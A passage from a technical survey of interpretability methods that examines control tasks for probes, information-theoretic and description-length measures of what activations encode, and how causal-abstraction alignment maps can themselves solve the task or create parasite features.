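| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Reset GPT-2, real tags | Reset GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

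The prefix learns the least by itself when judged on the reset network, where its 13.1% accuracy on real tags barely beats the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag. But it is the worst of the three when judged by selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points compared with 24.4 for the hidden-layer probe and 40.8 for the linear probe.

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, which explains the conflict. The last column shows that it fell by 67 points between the two networks for the prefix, 24 for the hidden-layer probe and 13 for the linear probe. GPT-2 encodes the identity of each word, though not the random tags, and training evidently makes that identity easier to use.

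The objection is correct, but its consequences are limited. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers relied on the same fact, because the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with one layer and 65.2% with the other. Control accuracy measures how much a particular probe can get from particular activations by looking up words, which is enough to compare two probes on the same activations. On the trained GPT-2, the hidden-layer probe was about 21 points better at memorising than the linear one. Comparing selectivity between layers or models is riskier, because a change may come from the activations alone.

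The reset network isn't a clean test of the prefix either, because a prefix works through GPT-2's own layers and resetting the weights disrupts the computation it needs. The prefix's failure on the reset network is therefore weak evidence that it can't memorise, especially as it reached 74.5% on arbitrary tags when the weights were intact. Li, Cotterell and Sachan acknowledge that a trained prefix might learn the task on its own.

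Untrained networks also vary widely in how far they fall behind trained ones. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM was 3 points behind the best trained network, while the reset GPT-2 was 46 points behind with a hidden-layer probe. The networks, the data and the amount of probe training all differed, so it is hard to say why. But a large gap between a trained and an untrained network does not by itself show that the probe cannot do the task.

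Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by publishing both accuracies instead of only the difference. A selectivity of 20 percentage points could come from scores of 95% and 75%, or from 60% and 40%, and the likely explanations are different.

### Controls for other tasks

Giving each word a random tag makes sense as a control when a probe is likely to succeed just by recognizing the word. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, applied this control to twelve tasks, using saved copies of two Pythia language models from 19 points in their training. Selectivity was negative throughout on two tasks, predicting how far a word is from the word it depends on and how deep it sits in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties depend heavily on context, while the random labels depended only on the word,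 which is easy to read from the activations, so the control was the easier task. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, so a negative value doesn't mean that the information was missing.

The control failed in the other direction on tasks about how common a word or sequence of words is. The researchers had made sure that no sequence appeared in both the training and test data, so the control probes had nothing familiar to look up and always did worse than predicting the average. Their scores were negative, so subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. The ceiling in Hewitt and Liang's design is at its lowest here, and the control can't detect memorising at all.

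*Cosine Misleads* (2026) probably has a similar weakness. It adapts the control to multiple-choice questions about images by assigning each question a random answer letter. Unlike words, questions don't normally recur. If the test questions are new, even a flexible probe can't use the letters it memorised, so its control accuracy should be near chance. Selectivity is then mostly the probe's accuracy above chance on the real task.

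*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues against using word-based controls for a probe that counts characters, because a token's identity gives such a probe no basis for an answer. That is reasonable for words the probe was not trained on. But a word's letter counts never change, so a probe could memorise them for words that recur.

When a probe's likely shortcut is something other than the word, the control task has to be based on that shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to control for position. They took activations from each point in a model's chain of thought and inserted them, one at a time, into a second run where the model had to answer immediately. If the second run gave the right answer, they labelled the inserted activation "recovering". They then trained linear probes to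 predict this label on new questions.

Activations from early in the chain are more likely to be recovering. A probe could therefore estimate how far along the chain it is and guess from that. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. In one, all activations at the same position get the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by working out the position. In the other, they shuffle the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the link to particular questions is gone. The average AUCs over 25 tasks were:

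| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The shuffled labels give the more useful comparison, because they preserve the shortcut available in the real task. A probe that uses position alone scores only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. The real probes beat this control on every task with both models, although the margin was only 0.04 for Qwen on questions about causal judgement.

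So position explains little of the result, but the probe could be using another shortcut. Activations at the same position come from different questions, and some questions may be easier to recover than others. A probe that detected easy questions would also beat the shuffled control, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to difficulty as well as to every other feature of the questions. Shuffling labels only among questions of similar difficulty would be a stricter test.

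Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, experimented on models that had learned to track something as they read, such as the number of open brackets at each point in a string. For the control, Jiang shuffled whole label sequences, so that each string received the complete series of labels from another string. The labels still rose and fell realistically, but they no longer matched the brackets.

On the bracket task, guessing from position alone was right 24.2% of the time. Control probes averaged between 24.2% and 24.3%, while real probes reached 100%. This rules out position as the explanation, but the real probes could still be computing the number of open brackets themselves.

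### What random labels cannot detect

The number of unclosed brackets is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. As Jiang points out, a linear probe can compute it from any activations that contain those two counts. The probe would do the subtraction itself and answer correctly on strings it had never seen. Subtraction wouldn't help with shuffled labels, so the probe would fail the control task and appear highly selective.

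The same can happen with parts of speech. ELMo builds its word vectors from spelling, so a probe might learn that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs and apply the rule to new words. Random tags follow no such rule, so they can show that a probe can look up words, but not that it can work out the answer in a more general way.

This makes one common reading of selectivity too generous. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rightly recommend that every probing study include a control-task baseline. But they also write that high selectivity indicates that the representation (the activations under study) "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity supports a weaker conclusion, that memorising arbitrary labels doesn't explain the score.

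Some recent studies add a classifier that has no access to the activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the labels to test whether the probe's score depends on the link between activations and labels. It also runs a classifier on the scenario texts alone, split into strings of three to five characters, to test how much of the answer is available from the surface of the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for test questions that a model saw in training, requires both a randomised-label task and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

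Such baselines can be strong. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues tested how well a probe could predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Always choosing the more common form was right 66.9% of the time, and a rule that used only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time. A probe with 85% accuracy would therefore barely improve on the last-word rule, even though it would beat the simpler baseline by about 18 points.

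Jiang changed what the target models had learned. One group learned to predict the type of the most recent bracket still open, and another learned to predict only how many brackets were open. Jiang then trained probes on both groups to identify the type of bracket. Jiang matched the test cases so that the bracket counts and the last four symbols gave no clue to the type, and classifiers using those features scored exactly 50%.

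Probes on the third of four layers scored 96.1% for transformers trained on bracket type and 54.3% for transformers trained on the exact number. The inputs and the probe design were the same, so the probe evidently couldn't solve the task from just any activations. But the models trained on the number may have discarded the bracket types, which their task didn't require. The comparison shows that the target's training made the answer accessible, but not whether the target had already worked out the answer or had only kept the information needed to do so in a convenient form.

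Random labels are least useful as a control when the checker already has knowledge that helps with the task. Suppose researchers fine-tune a language model to read another model's activations and name the currency of the country mentioned in a text. The checker can also read the text. It is right 95% of the time on countries that were not in the fine-tuning data. For a control, the researchers assign each country a random currency and fine-tune a second copy. This copy is right 5% of the time, because knowledge of the world doesn't help it predict random labels and it can't have memorised the labels of countries that are new to it.

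The selectivity is 90 points, far higher than for any of Hewitt and Liang's probes. But the first checker might have ignored the activations and answered from the text and its own knowledge. If it still scores 95% without the activations, the uplift is zero.

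## Measuring the information a limited probe can use

Control tasks are based on the assumption that a probe can be too powerful. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Their argument is mathematically sound, but it makes probing look pointless. Other researchers responded with measures that build a probe's limits into its score.

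### The case for the strongest probe

The argument starts from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let T be a word's part-of-speech tag and R the activations that the probe reads. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

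I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probability of each tag given the activations, but a probe can estimate it. If the probe assigns the correct tag a probability of q, its loss on that word is −log₂ q bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and one quarter gives 2 bits. No probe's expected loss on new data can be lower than H(T | R). An average loss of L bits is therefore evidence that the activations contain at least H(T) − L bits about the tag. For English, Pimentel and colleagues put H(T) at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, a 2018 language model, had a loss of 0.23 bits, which implies at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag.

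A weaker probe has a higher loss and so underestimates the information. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy", because a probe measures what the activations encode by learning the task from them.

The trouble comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing cannot add information. For a sentence S and any function f,

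I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A model's activations are a function of the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. Now suppose that different sentences always produce different activations. Some function g can then recover the sentence from the activations, and applying the inequality to g gives

I(T; S) = I(T; g(f(S))) ≤ I(T; f(S))

The model's activations must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and so must those of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. The question of whether a model encodes parts of speech therefore has the same answer for nearly every model. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and called the search for syntax in activations "nonsensical" under their own definition.

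### Assumptions and replies

The assumption that activations are unique is plausible. Ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic, there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences should almost never share one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, the design used by most current chatbots but not by BERT. With randomly chosen starting weights, the probability that two different inputs produce the same activations at the last position is zero, and ordinary training keeps it at zero. Exceptions require deliberate choices, such as rounding the numbers coarsely or giving two words identical vectors. The team also found no matches in billions of comparisons on six models.

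They also recovered exact input texts from activations by trying possible tokens (words or pieces of words) one position at a time until the activations matched. This shows that the activations contain the information in the text, but a checker that recovered the text would still have to work out the tags, and so would be doing the whole task itself.

The argument also assumes unlimited data and computation. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) object that an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but is useless to a reader without the key. They conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues had already conceded that a model may make information easier to extract, and urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

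Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show why a definition was needed. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's activations should in theory contain at least as much information about the tag, but the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, and it was −0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. Even the strongest probes they could train were therefore limited, so their results partly measured how easily the information could be extracted.

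They also objected that control tasks penalise a good probe for memorising words, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. That is true of people, but a tag the probe memorised is in the probe's weights and reveals nothing about what the target learned.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction by splitting a probe's loss into parts:

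loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + the probe's own error

A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe with little error, and they equate little error with learning the task. The formula is correct, but the error is never negative, so a probe can't have a low loss unless the activations contain the information. The formula doesn't show how much work the probe did to extract it.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls, but across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one control gave similarly low correlations, but that is a poor reason to treat the controls as interchangeable.

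### Counting the bits needed to learn the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe predicts labels and how much effort that takes. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives a label a probability of p, an efficient code can send that label in about −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when p is close to 1.

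Alice and Bob don't start with a trained probe, so they build one as they go. This is called online coding:

1. They agree on the probe's design, its training method and its random seed. They divide the data into eleven blocks. The first holds 0.1% of the dataset, and each later block roughly doubles the total sent so far.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels with a code that treats all labels as equally likely. With 45 tags, each label costs log₂ 45, or 5.49 bits.
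3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the first block. Their probes are identical, so Alice can use hers to encode the second block and Bob can use his to decode it.
4. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, use it for the next block, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total cost is

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. Alice never sends the probe's weights, but a probe that needs many examples makes expensive predictions in the early blocks. A short codelength therefore means that the probe found the pattern quickly.

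Voita and Titov used ELMo and the same real and random tags as Hewitt and Liang. The training data had 950,028 words, so the first block cost about 5,200 bits. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which is flexible enough to memorise a great deal. Codelengths are in kilobits of 1,024 bits:

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
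|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| ELMo, second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Without any learning, the labels would take about 5,095 kilobits to encode. On the first layer, the real tags took 0.10 bits per word and the random tags took 0.56. The accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits.

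On the input word vectors, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, because the word alone fixes its random tag, whereas its real tag sometimes depends on context that these vectors lack. But the probe has to learn the random tags word by word, so they still take more bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

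In their other version, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, and weights that need high precision take more bits. The first-layer codelengths were similar, at 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random ones. Training the probe to minimize codelength also removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save on the labels. The two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random tags. A probe apparently needs fewer examples and fewer units when the labels follow a regular pattern.

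Codelength also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. On a larger dataset, first-layer probes reached 97.8% accuracy with ELMo and 95.7% with a copy whose layers had random weights. The codelengths were 192 kilobits for ELMo and 294 for the random copy.

A codelength is meaningful only when compared with others for the same data, because it grows with the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) avoids this problem with a simpler measure, the number of examples a probe needs to reach a chosen loss.

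A short codelength also doesn't prove that the target solved the task. A probe that subtracts closing brackets from opening ones learns a simple rule, so its code would be short too. A language model used as a probe might need very few labels to name the world's currencies if its training already covered them, so its code would be short from the start.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate what training taught a model from what it could already do. They take the online codelength for n labels and subtract n times the final model's loss on new data:

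excess description length = online codelength − n × final loss

Suppose two models end with a loss of 0.2 bits per label after 1,000 labels. One had that loss from the beginning, so its codelength is 200 bits and its excess is zero. The other began by guessing and has a codelength of 500 bits, so its excess is 300 bits, which is the amount of information its weights gained from training. Labels that follow no pattern also give an excess near zero, because the model can't predict them either early in training or at the end.

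A small excess and a low final loss would suggest that training on labels taught the checker little. Its ability could then come from the target's activations or from the checker's earlier training, and researchers would have to withhold the activations to find out which.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the predictor instead of counting its training costs. Researchers first choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that a signal X gives about a label Y is

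I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach without the signal, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest any of them can reach with the signal. Every predictor must be able to ignore the signal, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

With a smaller family of predictors, processing can increase usable information. The data-processing inequality holds for ideal predictors because they can compute f(X) from X, so receiving f(X) adds no information. A limited predictor may be unable to do that computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, where someone who can read but can't break a code gets almost nothing from an encrypted message and a lot from the decrypted text.

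A small example shows how the choice of family affects the result. Suppose a text states the positions of two switches that control a lamp. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. The label is whether the lamp is on. The target reads the text, and its activations are three numbers. Two give the switches' positions, and the third is 1 if exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise.

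The strong family contains every lookup table from inputs to probabilities. The weak family contains only linear predictors, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The lowest average losses, in bits, are:

| Family | No input | Text | Activations | Gain of activations over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear predictors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A lookup table needs only four entries to predict the lamp correctly from the text. A linear predictor can't do it, because moving the first switch up turns the lamp on if the second is down and off if the second is up, so no single weight for the first switch works. The best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half. Given the activations, it can read the third number and get its loss as close to zero as one likes.

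The strong family's zero gain means that the activations contain nothing about the lamp that the text doesn't. The target may still have worked out the answer. A target that only copied the switch positions would also produce zero gain, because the lookup table can work out the answer from those positions. For an overseer with such a capable checker, this target's activations have no value on this task.

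The weak family's gain of 1 bit means that some step between the text and the activations combined the two positions, since the probe could not. The target may not have learned to do this in training, because an untrained network with enough random units would usually make the answer available to a linear predictor too. The comparison with an untrained network is therefore still necessary. The target may also never use the third number.

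Both results are correct, so the family has to suit the question. Hewitt and colleagues say that researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory, as a hypothesis about how the activations encode the property. In oversight, a sensible choice would be the checkers that developers could use. A smaller family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues proved limits on the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample, which are tighter for simpler families.

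Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the earlier case for the strongest probe by limiting the data instead of the family of probes. They acknowledged that the 2020 argument had considered only the case of unlimited data, where there is no reason to use a pretrained model. They measure the information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. As the number of examples grows, this quantity approaches mutual information if the learner can represent the true probabilities, and usable information otherwise.

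Unlike either of those, this measure can be negative. Probes trained on few examples of English dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, did worse with activations from BERT and two similar models than without them. The probes overfitted because the activations have many dimensions. With fastText vectors, the measure was positive even with few examples. An overseer with few labelled examples may therefore get more from a simpler signal that contains less information in total.

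### What activations add to a baseline

Researchers usually measure what a model adds to a simpler source, such as word identity, by training a probe on each and subtracting the simpler source's score from the model's. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can be very misleading when the two sources are informative about different things. Suppose 10 of 100 words have tags that depend on context. Word identity alone gives 95 correct tags, and some activations reveal the tags of those 10 words and nothing about the others. A probe on the activations might get 28 right, including some lucky guesses. Subtraction gives −67, even though the activations supply the context-dependent tags that word identity can't determine.

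Conditional probing gives the probe both sources. With B for the baseline and R for the activations, the score is

performance(B and R) − performance(B alone)

In the example, the two together give 100 correct tags, so the activations add 5. If performance is the negative of the average loss, the result estimates conditional usable information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

This is the uplift, in bits, that the best predictor in the family gets from the activations, where the baseline is everything the checker has without them. An ideal predictor doesn't need the baseline as a separate input if the activations contain all the information in it. A limited probe does, because it may not be able to extract that information.

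Hewitt and colleagues used the method to revisit ELMo's two layers, whose ranking by accuracy was the reverse of their ranking by selectivity. With linear probes and 17 coarse part-of-speech tags, ordinary subtraction showed 0.20 bits more usable information in the first layer than in the input word vectors, and 0.16 bits more in the second. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still scored slightly higher, but about half of the second layer's deficit had come from losing information already in the word vectors. These results support the explanation that word identity distorted the comparison, as the selectivity scores suggested, but they don't support ranking the second layer above the first.

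In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers, subtracting the baseline's score suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information not available from the word vectors lasts into deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the results for named entities and sentiment, so the correction matters mainly where the baseline already explains much of the answer.

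### Accuracy against complexity

Every measure so far reduces the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity to one number. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) instead trains many probes on the same activations and plots each one's accuracy against its complexity. The probes for which no other is both simpler and more accurate form a curve called the Pareto frontier. If one model's curve is above another's everywhere, its activations allow more accurate predictions at every level of probe complexity.

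They measured complexity in several ways. For linear probes, one measure was the rank of the weight matrix, which limits how many independent combinations of the activations a probe can use. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorise.

The curves show that choosing a probe only for its simplicity is no safer than choosing it only for its accuracy. The simplest probes can use little beyond the identity of a word, so they do best with one-hot vectors, which encode only that identity. On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity when the researchers measured complexity by the overall size of a linear probe's weights. Barez and colleagues advise preferring simple probes when possible, which is reasonable, but a very simple probe could hide most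 of what a model contributes.

This result was partly due to the task, because looking up each word's tag in the training data was right 83% to 87% of the time in four of the five languages, which leaves little for a language model to add. The researchers then tried dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They compared the areas under the frontiers, measuring a probe's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled labels. In English, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and one-hot vectors 0.32. In Marathi, BERT scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27, perhaps because the Marathi training set has only about 3,000 words.

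Different measures of complexity can give different frontiers, and there is no agreed way to choose among them. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) counts the bits needed to send a probe's parameters, which lets it compare probes of very different designs. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) searches a family of probes for the one that best balances fit and complexity on each set of activations. The best probe differed between sets of activations, so an experiment with a single probe design can favour one model by accident.

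The number of bits in a probe's parameters also limits how much it could have memorised. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives a limit on training accuracy for a probe with P bits of parameters, trained on N yes-or-no labels that the target's own weights contain no knowledge of. The maximum margin above chance is proportional to √(P/N), so 100 times as many labels cut it to a tenth. This helps rule out memorising, since a small probe can't store a million arbitrary answers. But a short rule takes up few bits however many labels it predicts, so the limit can't rule out a probe that works out the answers from the inputs preserved in the activations.

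## Causal tests and maps that are too powerful

A high probe score shows that a property can be read from the target's activations, but the target may never use that property, and the probe may have computed it itself. Many researchers have therefore turned to interventions, in which they change the activations in the middle of a run and check whether the target's behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts.

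Causal tests can have the same confound as probes, even though the target's own later layers produce the output. To change a variable, researchers must first find it in the activations, and they usually train a map to do that. A powerful enough map can do the task itself.

### Swapping one variable

Suppose researchers suspect that a language model adds two-digit numbers as pupils do. The algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a carry to 1 if their sum exceeds 9, then adds the tens digits and the carry. To test this, the researchers take two problems and swap the carry:

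| | Problem | Carry | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27 + 64 | 1 | 91 |
| Source | 18 + 11 | 0 | 29 |
| Base with the source's carry | 27 + 64 | 0 | 81 |

The algorithm's answer after the swap is 81. The researchers then attempt the same swap inside the network:

1. They run the network on both problems and record the activations at one layer.
2. They apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into a new list of numbers, some of them reserved for the carry.
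3. They replace the base's carry numbers with the source's and leave the rest alone.
4. They reverse the map to get activations again, and let the network finish the base problem from there.

The swap succeeds if the network answers 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, over many pairs of inputs, where the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If some alignment map makes every swap match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of these swaps.

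Researchers usually train the map on swaps labelled with the algorithm's answers, while the network's weights stay fixed. The map therefore learns from labels, as a probe does. In most studies, researchers allow only linear maps because they assume that networks store variables along particular directions in their activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

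### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, for swaps that use values the network can produce from real inputs. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that they could be listed one by one, as texts can.
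2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are some activations that lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions is far-fetched. The argument for using the strongest possible probe also relied on the second, and the team found no violations of it in the small networks it studied. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but apparently rarely does in practice.

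The proof constructs a map. In the addition example, this map would write a code for the whole problem into every number on its new list. This is possible because there are more real numbers than problems. After the swap, the carry's place holds the code for 18 + 11 and the other places hold the code for 27 + 64. The reverse map can decode both problems, look up the algorithm's answer of 81, and produce activations that make the network output 81.

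The map then does the arithmetic, and the network's later layers only output the result. The same construction would work even for an algorithm that nobody believes the network uses, provided the algorithm gives the right answers when nothing is swapped. The argument for using the strongest probe had the same problem.

### Networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training would find one, using three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable must have its own neurons. The linear map rotates or reflects the activations. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network whose size the researchers could vary.

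One task used four groups of four numbers. The answer is "true" if the first two groups match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A small three-layer network learned this with over 99% accuracy. The researchers tested an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy dropped substantially at the third layer, which would suggest that the results of the two checks are harder to find there. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the map.

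The other task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The researchers used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With the most powerful non-linear maps, the results on the two tasks were:

| Network | Can it do the task? | Interchange intervention accuracy |
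|---|---|---|
| Matching network, trained | Yes | Near-perfect |
| Matching network, untrained | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia 410M, trained | Yes | Near-perfect |
| Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | No | Lower than when untrained |
| Pythia, all sizes, untrained | No | 100% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the matching task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained networks, and these results are a separate kind of evidence. An untrained Pythia model has learned nothing about names or giving, yet the algorithm still matched it perfectly, so the map must have supplied the missing ability.

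Training lowered interchange intervention accuracy in the two smallest Pythia models, which should not have happened if this accuracy measured what a network had learned. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information it needs.

All three kinds of map, including the non-linear maps, stayed near 50% accuracy for an algorithm that stores a copy of the first group of numbers. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on the examples it was trained on. It was probably too small to represent the very complicated map in the proof.

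### Three ways to check the map

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. Pythia 410M began to master the names task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own, whereas a large non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training. That makes the linear results more believable, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task. And if a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map may miss it.

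Researchers could instead measure how complex a map has to be, much as others have done for probes. Small non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy on Pythia 410M only later in training, so the necessary complexity fell as the model learned the task.

Another safeguard is to test on new inputs, where a map that has memorised its training examples should fail. Accuracy on the names task was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common, so the 100% score for untrained models depended on familiar names. But new inputs don't expose every map that does the task itself. The matching task used fresh random numbers for testing, and the map for the untrained network still scored over 80%. It had evidently learned a general rule for matching, which works on new inputs whether the network or the map applies it.

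The most direct check is to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well there, its success is not evidence of what the target learned. As with probes, a large gap between the trained and untrained results is harder to interpret.

### False pathways in linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions is less safe than it seems. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that matches verbs to subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Some direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 when the subject is a man and +1 when it is a woman. Nothing in the model reads this neuron, so it can't affect the output.

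Suppose that negative values along the verb direction produce "is" and positive values produce "are". The activations for two sentence openings might be:

| Opening | Gender neuron | Verb direction |
|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −0.5 |
| The man's sentence after the swap | 0 | +0.5 |

The alignment map uses the diagonal between the two directions as its variable. Copying the woman's position on that diagonal into the man's sentence adds 1 to both numbers, and the model continues with "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb only because the map reads gender from one direction and writes it to another that the model never connects with gender. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

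They proved that an invertible linear map can do this if one direction cleanly separates two groups of inputs, another direction steers the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

They also found parasite features in real models, without adding any neurons. Their maps were rotations followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, such a map made the subject's gender control the verb in sentences outside the training set. Rotations alone were less effective in that model but worked about as well as the adjusted maps in GPT-2 Medium.

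In the same study's addition example, Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but pure rotations can't isolate a carry in its activations. Slightly more flexible maps appeared to isolate one. The researchers then trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and accuracy was at least 96.6% for every amount. Carrying a one never changes a sum by any of these amounts, so the maps must have created those links. The link to 10 could still be real, but the test is poor evidence for it because it also succeeded with the other amounts.

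The positions of ordinary inputs give another clue. When the researchers mapped the genuine connection between a subject's number and its verb, sentences with plural subjects were already in the region where the model outputs plural verbs. In the gender case, both groups were in the singular region, and only the swap moved them out.

A parasite feature must link two "causally independent" directions, but the paper defines independence only informally, which weakens the account. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but a carry and the tens digit are supposed to be related, so calling the feature that links them parasitic depends on the additional tests.

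### Why deleting one direction proves little

In one of those tests, the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map had used for the carry. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the model doesn't use those dimensions, but noted that models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

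Jiang gives a reason to be cautious about such results. Researchers often delete the direction a probe found and measure how much worse the target performs. They read a large drop as a sign that the target needs the information, and no drop as a sign that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information.

Suppose the activations contain the same yes-or-no variable twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can read the second copy perfectly. If the target's later layers read only the first copy, the target's performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they read only the second, performance doesn't change, however much the target depends on the variable.

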